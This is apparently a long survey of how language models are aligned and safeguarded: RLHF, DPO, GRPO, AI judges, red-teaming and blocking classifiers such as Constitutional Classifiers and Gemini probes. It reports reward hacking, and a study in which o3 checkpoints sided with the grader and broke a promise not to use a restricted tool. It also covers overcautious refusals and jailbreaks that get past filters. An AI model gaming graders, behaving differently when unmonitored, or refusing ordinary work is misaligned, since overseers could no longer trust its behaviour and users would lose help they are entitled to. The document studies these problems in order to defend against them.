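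Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of ordinary GPT-3 85% of the time, partly because GPT-3 often continued an instruction instead of following it. When GPT-3 had a well-chosen prompt with examples, labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks that supplied the necessary information, such as summarising, the InstructGPT models made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

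Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly because training larger ones could be unstable, and these were enough to improve a model nearly 30 times their size.

InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, but this did not always make it safer. When the prompt asked for respectful text, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it was no less toxic, and when asked for toxic text it was much more toxic. It could also be too cautious. When asked what would happen to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to overdo humility because they had told labellers to reward it.

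The 40 or so contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first, so the model hadn't merely learned the tastes of particular individuals, although both groups came from the same hiring services.

### The alignment tax at different sizes

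Reinforcement learning at first made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this loss, known as an alignment tax, by mixing in pretraining updates, which trained the model to predict ordinary text. A stronger KL penalty worked less well because it substantially lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

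Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared seven sizes of model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the small models' average accuracy on seven standard tests. It raised the accuracy of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters when the test prompt had no worked examples, and made little difference when the prompt included them. The same pattern appeared in models that wrote Python, although prompting the largest of these helped slightly more than reinforcement learning did.

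In a footnote, Bai and colleagues warn that work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions. Someone who had tested the method only below 2 billion parameters might well have concluded that it made models nicer but less capable. However, nearly all the comparisons used to train the reward model were between answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so small models' answers were unlike those it had learned from. Small models' training was also less stable.

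Size isn't the whole explanation, either. OpenAI's models got worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, before OpenAI added the extra pretraining updates, yet Anthropic's large models improved on it without any such updates. The companies differed in their training data and in much else.

Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Larger reward models handled a mixture of the two better. Early versions of the assistant still went too far, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Labellers in the harmlessness task had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the data showed what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a difficult request would look like.

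### When comparisons beat imitation

Comparisons are slower to use than good examples, because a developer has to train a reward model first. In 2021, Askell and colleagues tested whether this extra step is worthwhile. They trained one set of models to imitate the better answer in each pair and another set to score it higher than the other answer, then measured how well each set picked out the better answer in pairs it hadn't seen.

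Scoring did much better than imitation, and improved faster with model size, when answers varied in quality: summaries, plausible endings to a description, and scenarios ranked by how pleasant they were. It had little or no advantage when answers were simply right or wrong, as with Python functions that pass or fail their tests, the last word of a passage, and four sets of moral judgments.

A developer who trains a model to imitate ranked answers can use only the best ones, which leaves little data, or a wider range, which teaches the model to write mediocre answers. A scorer can learn from mediocre answers without copying them. But the pass/fail result may depend on how good the imitating model already is. Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier helped a lot with arithmetic, and Askell and colleagues suggest that their imitation models did well on code because those models had already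 been trained on so much Python.

Much of today's reinforcement learning uses pass/fail rewards, which is compatible with Askell and colleagues' result. They tested a model's guess about whether code would pass, whereas modern training programs can run the code, which provides information that neither kind of model has.

### Automatic checks and AI judges

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, made this kind of reward famous. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), its reward for mathematics and code was a score for a correct answer plus a smaller weighted score for following the required format:

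$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{format}}$$

A program can compute both parts of the reward, so this stage needs no human labels or reward model. DeepSeek also did not use a model to grade each step of the reasoning. Training could exploit any flaws in such a model.

Developers increasingly use another language model, given written criteria, to judge qualities that no program can check, such as whether a letter of condolence is tactful. The written criteria replace thousands of human choices. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one recent version, in which a judge model compared each answer with a fixed alternative on nine attributes and chose one of five verdicts, from strongly against to strongly in favor. The training program then converted the verdict to a number between 0 and 1.

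Beam's developers also tried having the judge score answers one at a time, but the scores for a group of answers then covered only about a quarter of the available range. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers had similar trouble with absolute scores. Comparison has therefore remained in use even where human labellers no longer do it.

AI judges share some weaknesses with earlier reward models. Beam's judge preferred longer answers, as Stiennon and colleagues' reward model had, so the developers penalized length. In their first attempt, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited the judge. With the final recipe, quality kept improving throughout training. Beam beat a rival model 56.5% of the time in an automatic contest and 56.3% of the time with human raters. This is good evidence that a judge can predict average human preferences, though it comes from one comparison between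 two models.

### DPO: comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *InstructionCP* (2024) credits to Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, keeps the comparisons but does away with the separate reward model. It relies on a rearrangement from the first section, which gives the reward of a reply in terms of the ideal model's probabilities:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

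A reward model for pairs assumes that the chance of a person preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels the awkward term in $Z$. We can therefore put the model under training in place of $\pi^*$ and train it directly on pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the other one:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

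In the example with three replies, ideal training with β = 1 multiplies the third reply's probability by 3.43 and the second's by 1.26. The natural logarithm of 3.43/1.26 is 1, the difference between their rewards of 2 and 1. The formula therefore predicts that people will prefer the third reply to the second 73% of the time. If people choose as the formula predicts, the loss is lowest when the model assigns the probabilities that ideal training would produce.

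DPO needs no value function and doesn't require generating new answers during training, so it is much simpler to run than PPO. It still uses the original model as a reference, and β still controls how far the trained model moves from that reference. The main drawback is that the model learns only from stored preference pairs. If the trained model starts making a new kind of mistake, no pair will correct it until the developer collects more data.

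Meta used DPO to train Llama 3 on pairs of better and worse answers, and used it again as a light final stage for Llama 4 in 2025. DPO doesn't always replace the reward model, since Meta also used one to choose answers for Llama 3 to imitate.

### From PPO to GRPO

PPO's value function is expensive, since it is a second neural network that has to train alongside the first. GRPO replaces it with a simple average over several answers to the same question. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) gives the usual formula. Let $m$ be the average reward in the group, $s$ the standard deviation of those rewards, and $\delta$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer with reward $r$ then has the advantage

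$$A = \frac{r - m}{s + \delta}$$

In the previous section's example, two of eight solutions were correct, so subtracting the average left +0.75 for the correct ones and −0.25 for the incorrect ones. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives about +1.73 and −0.58. The rest of PPO is unchanged, including the limit on how far a token's probability can move in one step.

The average is a cruder baseline than a good value function. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training on a correct solution that contains a pointless detour also makes the detour more likely. Much of this effect should average out over enough solutions, since the detour will also appear in wrong ones.

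*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) introduced RL4LMs, a software library, and NLPO, a version of PPO that restricts which tokens the model may choose. The idea was that a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens gives reinforcement learning far too many options, which might be why training was unstable. NLPO keeps an older copy of the model and updates it periodically. At each step, the model being trained can choose only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability under that copy reaches, say, 90%.

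The researchers tested NLPO on a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 220-million-parameter T5. NLPO generally beat PPO, but sometimes by very little. When GPT-2 had to continue film reviews positively, NLPO raised the sentiment score from 0.489 to 0.611 and PPO raised it to 0.602, and both had the same perplexity. When both methods started from a model that had already been trained on examples, PPO scored slightly higher, at 0.626 to 0.620.

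None of the 2025 and 2026 recipes described here uses NLPO's mask. The mask added a copy of the model to an already complicated method for a small gain, while GRPO removed a network. A large vocabulary may also be less of a problem for better models, which already give most tokens almost no probability, but the 2022 experiments used only small models and couldn't test this.

### Why some developers drop the KL penalty

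In the same 2022 experiments, removing the KL penalty raised PPO's sentiment score from 0.602 to 0.838, but it also raised perplexity from 34 to 42. The model produced text that the sentiment classifier scored higher but that read less like a film review. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes software for training large models, similarly explains the penalty as a way to stop a model from exploiting a reward model's "blind spots".

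A learned scorer is reliable only for text similar to its training data, so it makes sense to penalize the model for moving away from such text. A program that checks the answer to an equation has no training data and is equally accurate whatever the solution's style, so a high score remains good evidence of a correct answer however much the model's writing changes. The penalty can even hinder learning, because a model that is learning to write long workings and correct its own mistakes has to write text that the original model would seldom produce.

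Developers therefore often leave the KL penalty out of large reasoning runs. Mistral, a French AI company, removed it when training its Magistral reasoning models in 2025. Removing the penalty also saves memory, because there is no need to keep a frozen copy of the original model. Stiennon and colleagues had to run four networks: the model under training, its frozen original, the reward model and the value function. A GRPO run with an automatic checker and no KL penalty needs only the model under training.

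The KL penalty was already weak in some earlier work. Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001 and wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The divergence was usually below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually below 0.1. On their reward scale, a 0.1 difference between two answers corresponds to people preferring the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. They relied more on large reward models and new data than on the penalty to keep the scores reliable.

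Some current research still uses the penalty, partly because it also keeps answers varied. *Frontier Learning* (2026) set β to zero for most of its reasoning experiments with small models, but for the longest runs it raised β to 0.0001 and loosened the upper limit on PPO's steps to stop the models from settling on a narrow range of answers. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* used a weight of 0.04 throughout, even though its tasks were mathematics and code.

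Checkable rewards don't entirely prevent reward hacking. A set of tests may cover only some of the ways a program can fail, so a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. A KL penalty might discourage some unusual forms of cheating, but it would also discourage correct solutions that are unusual.

### Fresh answers and fresh judgments

Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training improved summaries but made no difference to the style tasks. Labellers preferred the summaries from a model trained this way about 65% of the time over those from a model trained with the same number of comparisons collected at the start. Collecting comparisons throughout training helps for much the same reason as the KL penalty. As the model changes, it begins to write text that the reward model was not trained on, and new comparisons add that text to the reward model's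 training data.

Stiennon and colleagues' batches made this easier to manage, and Bai and colleagues made it routine. About once a week, they trained a new reward model and a new assistant, then had people compare the assistant's latest answers. To check that the benefit came from newer answers and not just from more data, they trained two assistants on equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The other used about 15,000 of these, 15,000 comparisons of best-of-n answers, and 15,000 comparisons of answers from models already trained with reinforcement learning. People clearly preferred the second assistant.

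The newer answers were harder to judge. The final reward model agreed with people 74% of the time on early answers, but only 67% on answers from the trained assistants. As models improve, developers may therefore learn less from each comparison, and labellers probably need to be more careful.

GRPO also depends on fresh answers, since the model writes a new group for each question during training. An automatic checker or an AI judge can score these answers immediately, which avoids the weekly wait for people. But new human comparisons were collected to correct the judge's mistakes, and new scores from an unchanged judge don't do that.

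### Models that side with the grader

The smart copiers learned to satisfy labellers who checked for copying, but nothing suggests that GPT-2 had a concept of a labeller. Recent models have learned a great deal about how companies train models, so they could try to work out what the grader will reward and do that instead of what their users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking.

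Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to help and a model that aims for a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards help. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain Python style while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader likes, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of that of users or OpenAI's leadership.

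They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. Their responses to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

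Another test concerned honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
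|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the model had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version could therefore look very honest for a poor reason, breaking its promise only 9% of the time. Its reasoning often stated the choice explicitly.

The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had developed a weaker tendency to cheat.

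These were unfinished versions of o3, so the experiment doesn't show how the released model would behave after safety training. The increase was also larger on some tests than others. But ordinary safety training may not fully fix the problem. When a developer penalizes bad behavior, a reward-seeking model can learn that this behavior scores badly and continue to seek high scores. It could then pass the developer's tests and behave differently where it predicted that it wouldn't be graded.

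A more accurate reward would have prevented the smart copiers, whose labellers rewarded the wrong thing, but it would not necessarily solve this problem. A reward-seeking model can score well under an accurate grader throughout training and still behave badly when there is no grader, or when it wrongly predicts what the grader will reward.

### Verdicts

| Part of the method | Verdict | Use in 2025 or 2026 |
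|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Survived | Google trained reward models for Gemma 3 on human feedback |
| Reward model | Survived | Gemma 3 used them alongside automatic checks |
| KL penalty | Survived, but now optional | DeepSeek-R1's version of GRPO included it; Magistral's did not |
| PPO | Survived in changed form | GRPO keeps its limited steps but replaces the value function |
| Fresh data during training | Survived in changed form | GRPO scores new answers continuously, often without people |
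| NLPO's token mask | Did not survive | None documented |

The evidence is weaker for the largest closed models. The brief remarks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, described in the first section, don't show how much human comparisons still matter alongside AI judges and automatic checks, or whether training includes a KL penalty.

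## Classifiers that block answers instead of steering them

Training makes harmful answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so companies also use classifiers to block requests and answers that look harmful. Their task is easier than that of the classifiers in PPLM and FUDGE, which had to estimate how an unfinished text would end. A blocking classifier only has to pass or stop a text, and it can stop one after harmful content appears.

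Blocking can also leave the model's other behavior almost unchanged. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful, and a perfect classifier rejects them and has the model try again. The harmless answers keep their relative probabilities, and the KL divergence from the original model is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02 nats.

Classifiers let some harmful text through and block some harmless text. The classifier gives each text a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the program blocks it. A lower threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. Users mind a false alarm more when the program refuses to answer than when it tries again out of their sight.

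### Chatbots that changed the subject

Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook added classifiers to a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). The classifiers had 256 or 622 million parameters and checked both the person's message and the bot's reply. If either looked offensive, the bot proposed a new topic, picked at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones. The researchers also considered PPLM but left it out of their experiments, noting that it was slow.

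To collect harder training examples, the researchers paid people to provoke chatbots into saying something offensive, which produced 5,784 conversations with about 79,000 messages. They tested the system on 180 more conversations of this kind, with three people judging each reply. They also measured how often the bot changed the subject in ordinary conversations.

| Classifier added to the chatbot | Acceptable replies when provoked | Subject changes in normal chat |
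|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| From earlier research | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| New, trained on existing data | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| New, also trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a detector of sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% |

Training on the provoked conversations reduced both kinds of error. However, the test conversations came from the same kind of collection, which favors classifiers trained that way. People found the chatbot with the 94.4% classifier about as engaging as the one with no classifier.

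The researchers also tried to build the classifier's filtering into the chatbot by replacing the reply in each flagged training example with a change of subject. The finished chatbot then needed no separate classifier, which is useful for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove a separate filter. But this method raised the share of acceptable replies to only 75.6%, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier checked the conversation directly.

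Google's LaMDA, a 2022 dialogue model with up to 137 billion parameters, combined blocking with best-of-n. It generated several candidate replies, predicted how safe each was, discarded those below a threshold, and returned the highest-rated of the rest.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research wanted a filter that would never fail. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used injury to a fictional character as a simple stand-in for a catastrophe. A 2.7-billion-parameter model continued fan fiction one sentence at a time, and a 304-million-parameter classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury.

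The researchers trained the first version of the classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts, about 10% of which described injuries. They then added nearly 19,000 examples from three rounds of attacks. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and contractors wrote more with a tool that suggested which words to change.

The researchers rejected any sentence that the classifier rated more than about 0.18% likely to describe an injury. On 100,033 new excerpts, the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries but rejected 24.5% of the harmless excerpts. About one accepted excerpt in 37,000 therefore contained an injury. Readers liked the filtered stories as much as the unfiltered ones, because a story can continue in many ways and the program could try again. A different harmless answer is much less useful to someone who asks a factual question.

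The attacks did not improve this result, since the first version also missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries. But they made it harder for contractors to find failures deliberately. The average time to find one rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz, was harsher in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). He wrote that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. After publication, a colleague used the tool for about 40 minutes to write a description of an unmistakable and gruesome death that the classifier rated at 0.10%, low enough to pass.

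Ziegler thought the attacks had been too mild and the retraining too infrequent. The researchers had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases. The classifier was also too small to learn much from them. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it still passed more than 99% of the tool-written examples held back for checking. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from learning to recognise the style of the attacks. In many of the failures, the classifier had also misunderstood the story, which a larger model would probably do less often.

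### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built much larger classifiers from its own language models and aimed them at a narrower danger. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that defeat a model's safeguards on most questions in a field.

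The "constitution" here is a list of forbidden and permitted topics, separate from the document that describes Claude's character. A model without harmlessness training wrote requests and answers on both kinds of topic, and software translated, paraphrased and disguised them to add variety. Including examples of permitted topics, such as school chemistry and water purification, improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by more than 40% at a fixed rate of false alarms.

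One classifier checks the request, and a second checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. Anthropic trained the second classifier much as Yang and Klein had trained FUDGE, by giving each unfinished text the label of the finished one, but uses its score only to stop the answer if the score crosses a threshold. Users can still watch the answer appear, without the wait that best-of-n requires.

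Sharma and colleagues tested two main systems. The first was a prototype, which about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours attacking for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a single method that got it to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it too impractical to use as a product.

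The second system used smaller classifiers with better training data and covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, while a model with safety training alone blocked 14%. The human attackers never targeted this system, so the strongest evidence of robustness and the best evidence of practicality come from different systems.

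The filter also affects some users much more than the low average suggests. The second system flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from one standard exam set but 26% of those from a much harder one, so a working chemist would notice it far more often than most people. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that part of the problem was a limited understanding of chemistry.

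### A cheap check before a costly one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. Attackers found 2 serious failures in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the previous design. The new classifier needed 50% more compute to run.

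Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap check examines every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a costlier check. If the checks cost $c_1$ and $c_2$, and a share $q$ of exchanges reaches the second, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

In the first cascade, the initial check was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second check and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. In the final version, the initial check was a linear probe on the main model's activations, which uses almost no extra compute.

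| Design | Cost of first check | Share passed on | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly check on everything | – | 100% | 1 |
| Small model first | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Linear probe first | about 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

The small model accounted for 77% of the first cascade's computation, so most of the further saving came from replacing it with a probe, which uses about an eighth as much. With a less demanding second check as well, the final system needed only 3.5% of the computation of Anthropic's previous one. If the previous system added about a quarter to the computation needed to run the model, as the 2025 estimate suggests, the new one adds about 1%.

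The first check in a cascade can be fairly inaccurate, because a false alarm only triggers the second, closer check. A missed attack is more serious, because it never reaches the second check. If the first check catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 94%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

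### PPLM's classifier as a monitor

The linear probe closely resembles the classifier that PPLM used in 2019. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies the activations $h_t$ at each token by a fixed list of weights $w$ and averages the results. PPLM's sentiment classifier averaged the activations first and then applied its weights. For a linear classifier, the order makes no difference:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w \cdot h_t \;=\; w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t\right)$$

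PPLM used the gradient of this score to change the activations, while a monitor only reads the score. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the monitor adds just one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

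The two methods are similar, but the probe wasn't developed from PPLM. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, traces linear probes to 2016 research on what a network's layers represent.

Monitoring also requires different training from steering. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon, ordinary training on labels for complete answers pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. A steering method would need that correct forecast, but a monitor shouldn't flag an answer until the harm appears. Anthropic's training therefore gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. It also averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

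The final system combines the probe's score with the second classifier's because the two tend to make different mistakes. In December 2025, Anthropic ran it in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which came from a different system and sample. Their table lists 0.073% for the previous system, so the improvement may be much smaller than that comparison suggests.

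The evidence that the final system is more robust is also weaker than it looks. Attackers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, a lower rate than for any earlier system in the paper. If the final system failed at the same rate as the previous one, we would expect 3.7 failures in that many attempts, but would still see one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system during the test. Expert attackers outside the reward programme found some for the first cascade, but needed considerable effort and automated tools.

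### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to classify because attackers and defenders ask about many of the same things. The probes read only the user's messages. The researchers trained them on short requests and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of text, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

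A probe that averages its score over the whole prompt failed almost completely on long attacks, because a short harmful request barely changes the average. The researchers' chosen design scores the tokens with a small neural network, takes a weighted average of the scores in each window of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to judge each request.

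| Error | Averaging linear probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Flags harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Misses short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses attacks disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

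The window probe did about as well as the language model on most of these tests while using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, but it missed twice as many disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

They also tested a cascade slightly different from Anthropic's. The probe's score settles a case when it is very low or very high, and only the doubtful cases go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of cases were passed on, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The false-alarm rates in the table also depend on the thresholds, which Google's researchers chose by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

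### Verdict

Blocking classifiers survived scaling. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic has measured its classifiers on production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI documents describing a similar cascade, whose first stage detects whether a conversation is about biology.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Sharma and colleagues had warned in 2025 that continued testing would probably expose new weaknesses, and that models with advanced scientific abilities would need other defences as well.

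PPLM's way of steering did not survive, but the kind of classifier it used did, in changed form, as a monitor. Such classifiers may yet be used for steering again, since Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future work could feed classifier signals directly into token sampling.

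## What the surviving techniques had in common

The table lists twelve techniques from 2019 to 2022, of which seven survived in some form. The second column gives the size of the language model in the earliest experiments, excluding any attached classifier or guide model.

| Technique | First tested on (parameters) | Where it acts | Verdict | What does its job now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 345 million | Activations, at every token | Did not survive | Instructions in the prompt |
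| Reweighting with a guide model (GeDi, FUDGE, DExperts) | 345 million to 1.5 billion | Next-token probabilities | Did not survive as steering | Training the model directly |
| Control codes and quality tags | 1.6 billion | Training text | Did not survive | Instructions in the prompt |
| Further training on clean text | 124 million | Weights | Did not survive | Preference training and blocking classifiers |
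| Filtering the training text | 1.4 billion | Training text | Survived | Filtering, now also against dangerous knowledge |
| Prompting with sample conversations | 13 million to 52 billion | Prompt | Survived | System prompts |
| Context distillation | 13 million to 52 billion | Weights | Survived in changed form | Training on answers written under a prompt, with the prompt removed |
| Training on written values (PALMS) | 125 million to 175 billion | Weights | Survived in changed form | The same idea, with model-written answers |
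| Best-of-n | 345 million, as part of PPLM | Finished answers | Survived in changed form | Best-of-n as a training target |
| RLHF | 774 million | Weights | Survived, with some parts replaced | Human comparisons, AI judges and automatic checks |
| NLPO's token mask | 117 and 220 million | Choice of tokens during training | Did not survive | Nothing; GRPO works without it |
| Blocking classifiers | 2.7 billion | Requests and answers | Survived | Larger classifiers behind cheap first checks |

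The size of the model on which a technique was first tested is a poor predictor of whether it survived. RLHF survived despite starting on a smaller model than GeDi or CTRL. The three techniques whose first tests included models with at least 52 billion parameters all survived in some form, but that may only mean that the people who proposed them worked at companies with large models.

### Cost per answer

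Most of the techniques that survived add little computation when the model generates an answer. RLHF, filtering and context distillation add none, because they change the model's weights, and best-of-n survived because developers moved it into training. PPLM, which made GPT-2 XL 52 times slower, is the obvious example of a technique that was too slow to survive.

But the other four failed techniques also needed little extra computation to produce an answer. Tags and further training on clean text leave that computation almost unchanged, and NLPO's mask was a change to training. GeDi's relative overhead shrinks as the main model grows. Its 345-million-parameter guide runs twice per token, which adds about 46% to the computation of a 1.5-billion-parameter model but would add about 1% to that of a 70-billion-parameter model. A guide that small might be too weak to steer the larger model, but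 computation alone can't explain why GeDi disappeared.

Companies also pay for extra computation when they value the result. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added almost a quarter to the cost of running the model. Kramár and colleagues note that using a second, equally capable language model to monitor every conversation could double the cost, so a cheap probe is attractive as a first check. A high cost per answer can rule out a method with only a modest benefit, but we can't tell from low cost alone which of several cheap methods will last.

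### The breadth of the target

Techniques with broad targets tended to survive. A reward model trained on human comparisons can score a reply to any request, while PPLM's list of science words can only make text more scientific. The pattern holds for nine of the eleven techniques that have a target (NLPO is excluded because it is a training algorithm that can optimize any reward). This count is generous because it treats PALMS, which covers eight sensitive topics, as broad.

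RLHF also counts as broad because it could easily take on a new target. Ziegler and colleagues first used it to make stories cheerful, and to get summaries instead, they only had to ask their labellers a different question.

Filtering and blocking classifiers are the two exceptions, and both benefit from having a narrow target. A developer can list the parts of weapons chemistry that a model should not explain, but nobody could write a comparable list for helpfulness.

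Token-by-token steering didn't survive with a broad target either. Proxy-tuning and Controlled Decoding both aimed at helpfulness, but neither has a documented use in a widely used model. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that Controlled Decoding did not meaningfully improve an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in two of the paper's evaluations with any reward model, strength, dataset size or architecture tested. If these two methods had their own rows in the table, the count would fall to nine out of thirteen.

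### Benefits that grow with the model

Prompting, PALMS and RLHF helped larger models more than smaller ones, while further training on clean text helped larger models less. This pattern matches which techniques survived, but the early experiments on PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and CTRL did not compare a range of model sizes, so they can't show whether these techniques, which make up most of the failures, fit it too.

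One early experiment did run several techniques side by side at different sizes. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to red team Anthropic's models, which means attacking them on purpose to find their failures. The workers made 38,961 attempts to get an assistant to say something harmful. They didn't know which of four systems they were talking to, and each system came in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

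- **Plain:** a base model with one sample conversation to set the format.
- **Prompted:** the same model with 14 conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- **Rejection sampling:** the prompted model wrote 16 replies, and the attacker saw the two that a reward model rated least harmful.
- **RLHF:** reinforcement learning trained the prompted model to score well on the same reward model.

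At each turn, the attacker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the attacker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers also scored every reply with the reward model and recorded the worst score in each conversation.

By the reward model's scores, only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. The other three systems showed no trend. Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack at the smaller sizes, and RLHF caught up with it at 52 billion parameters. The 14-conversation prompt made little difference at any size, and at 52 billion the prompted model scored slightly worse than the plain one. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because the same prompt had reduced toxicity in earlier tests. They suggest that completing half-sentences from the web is an easier test than facing a deliberate attacker.

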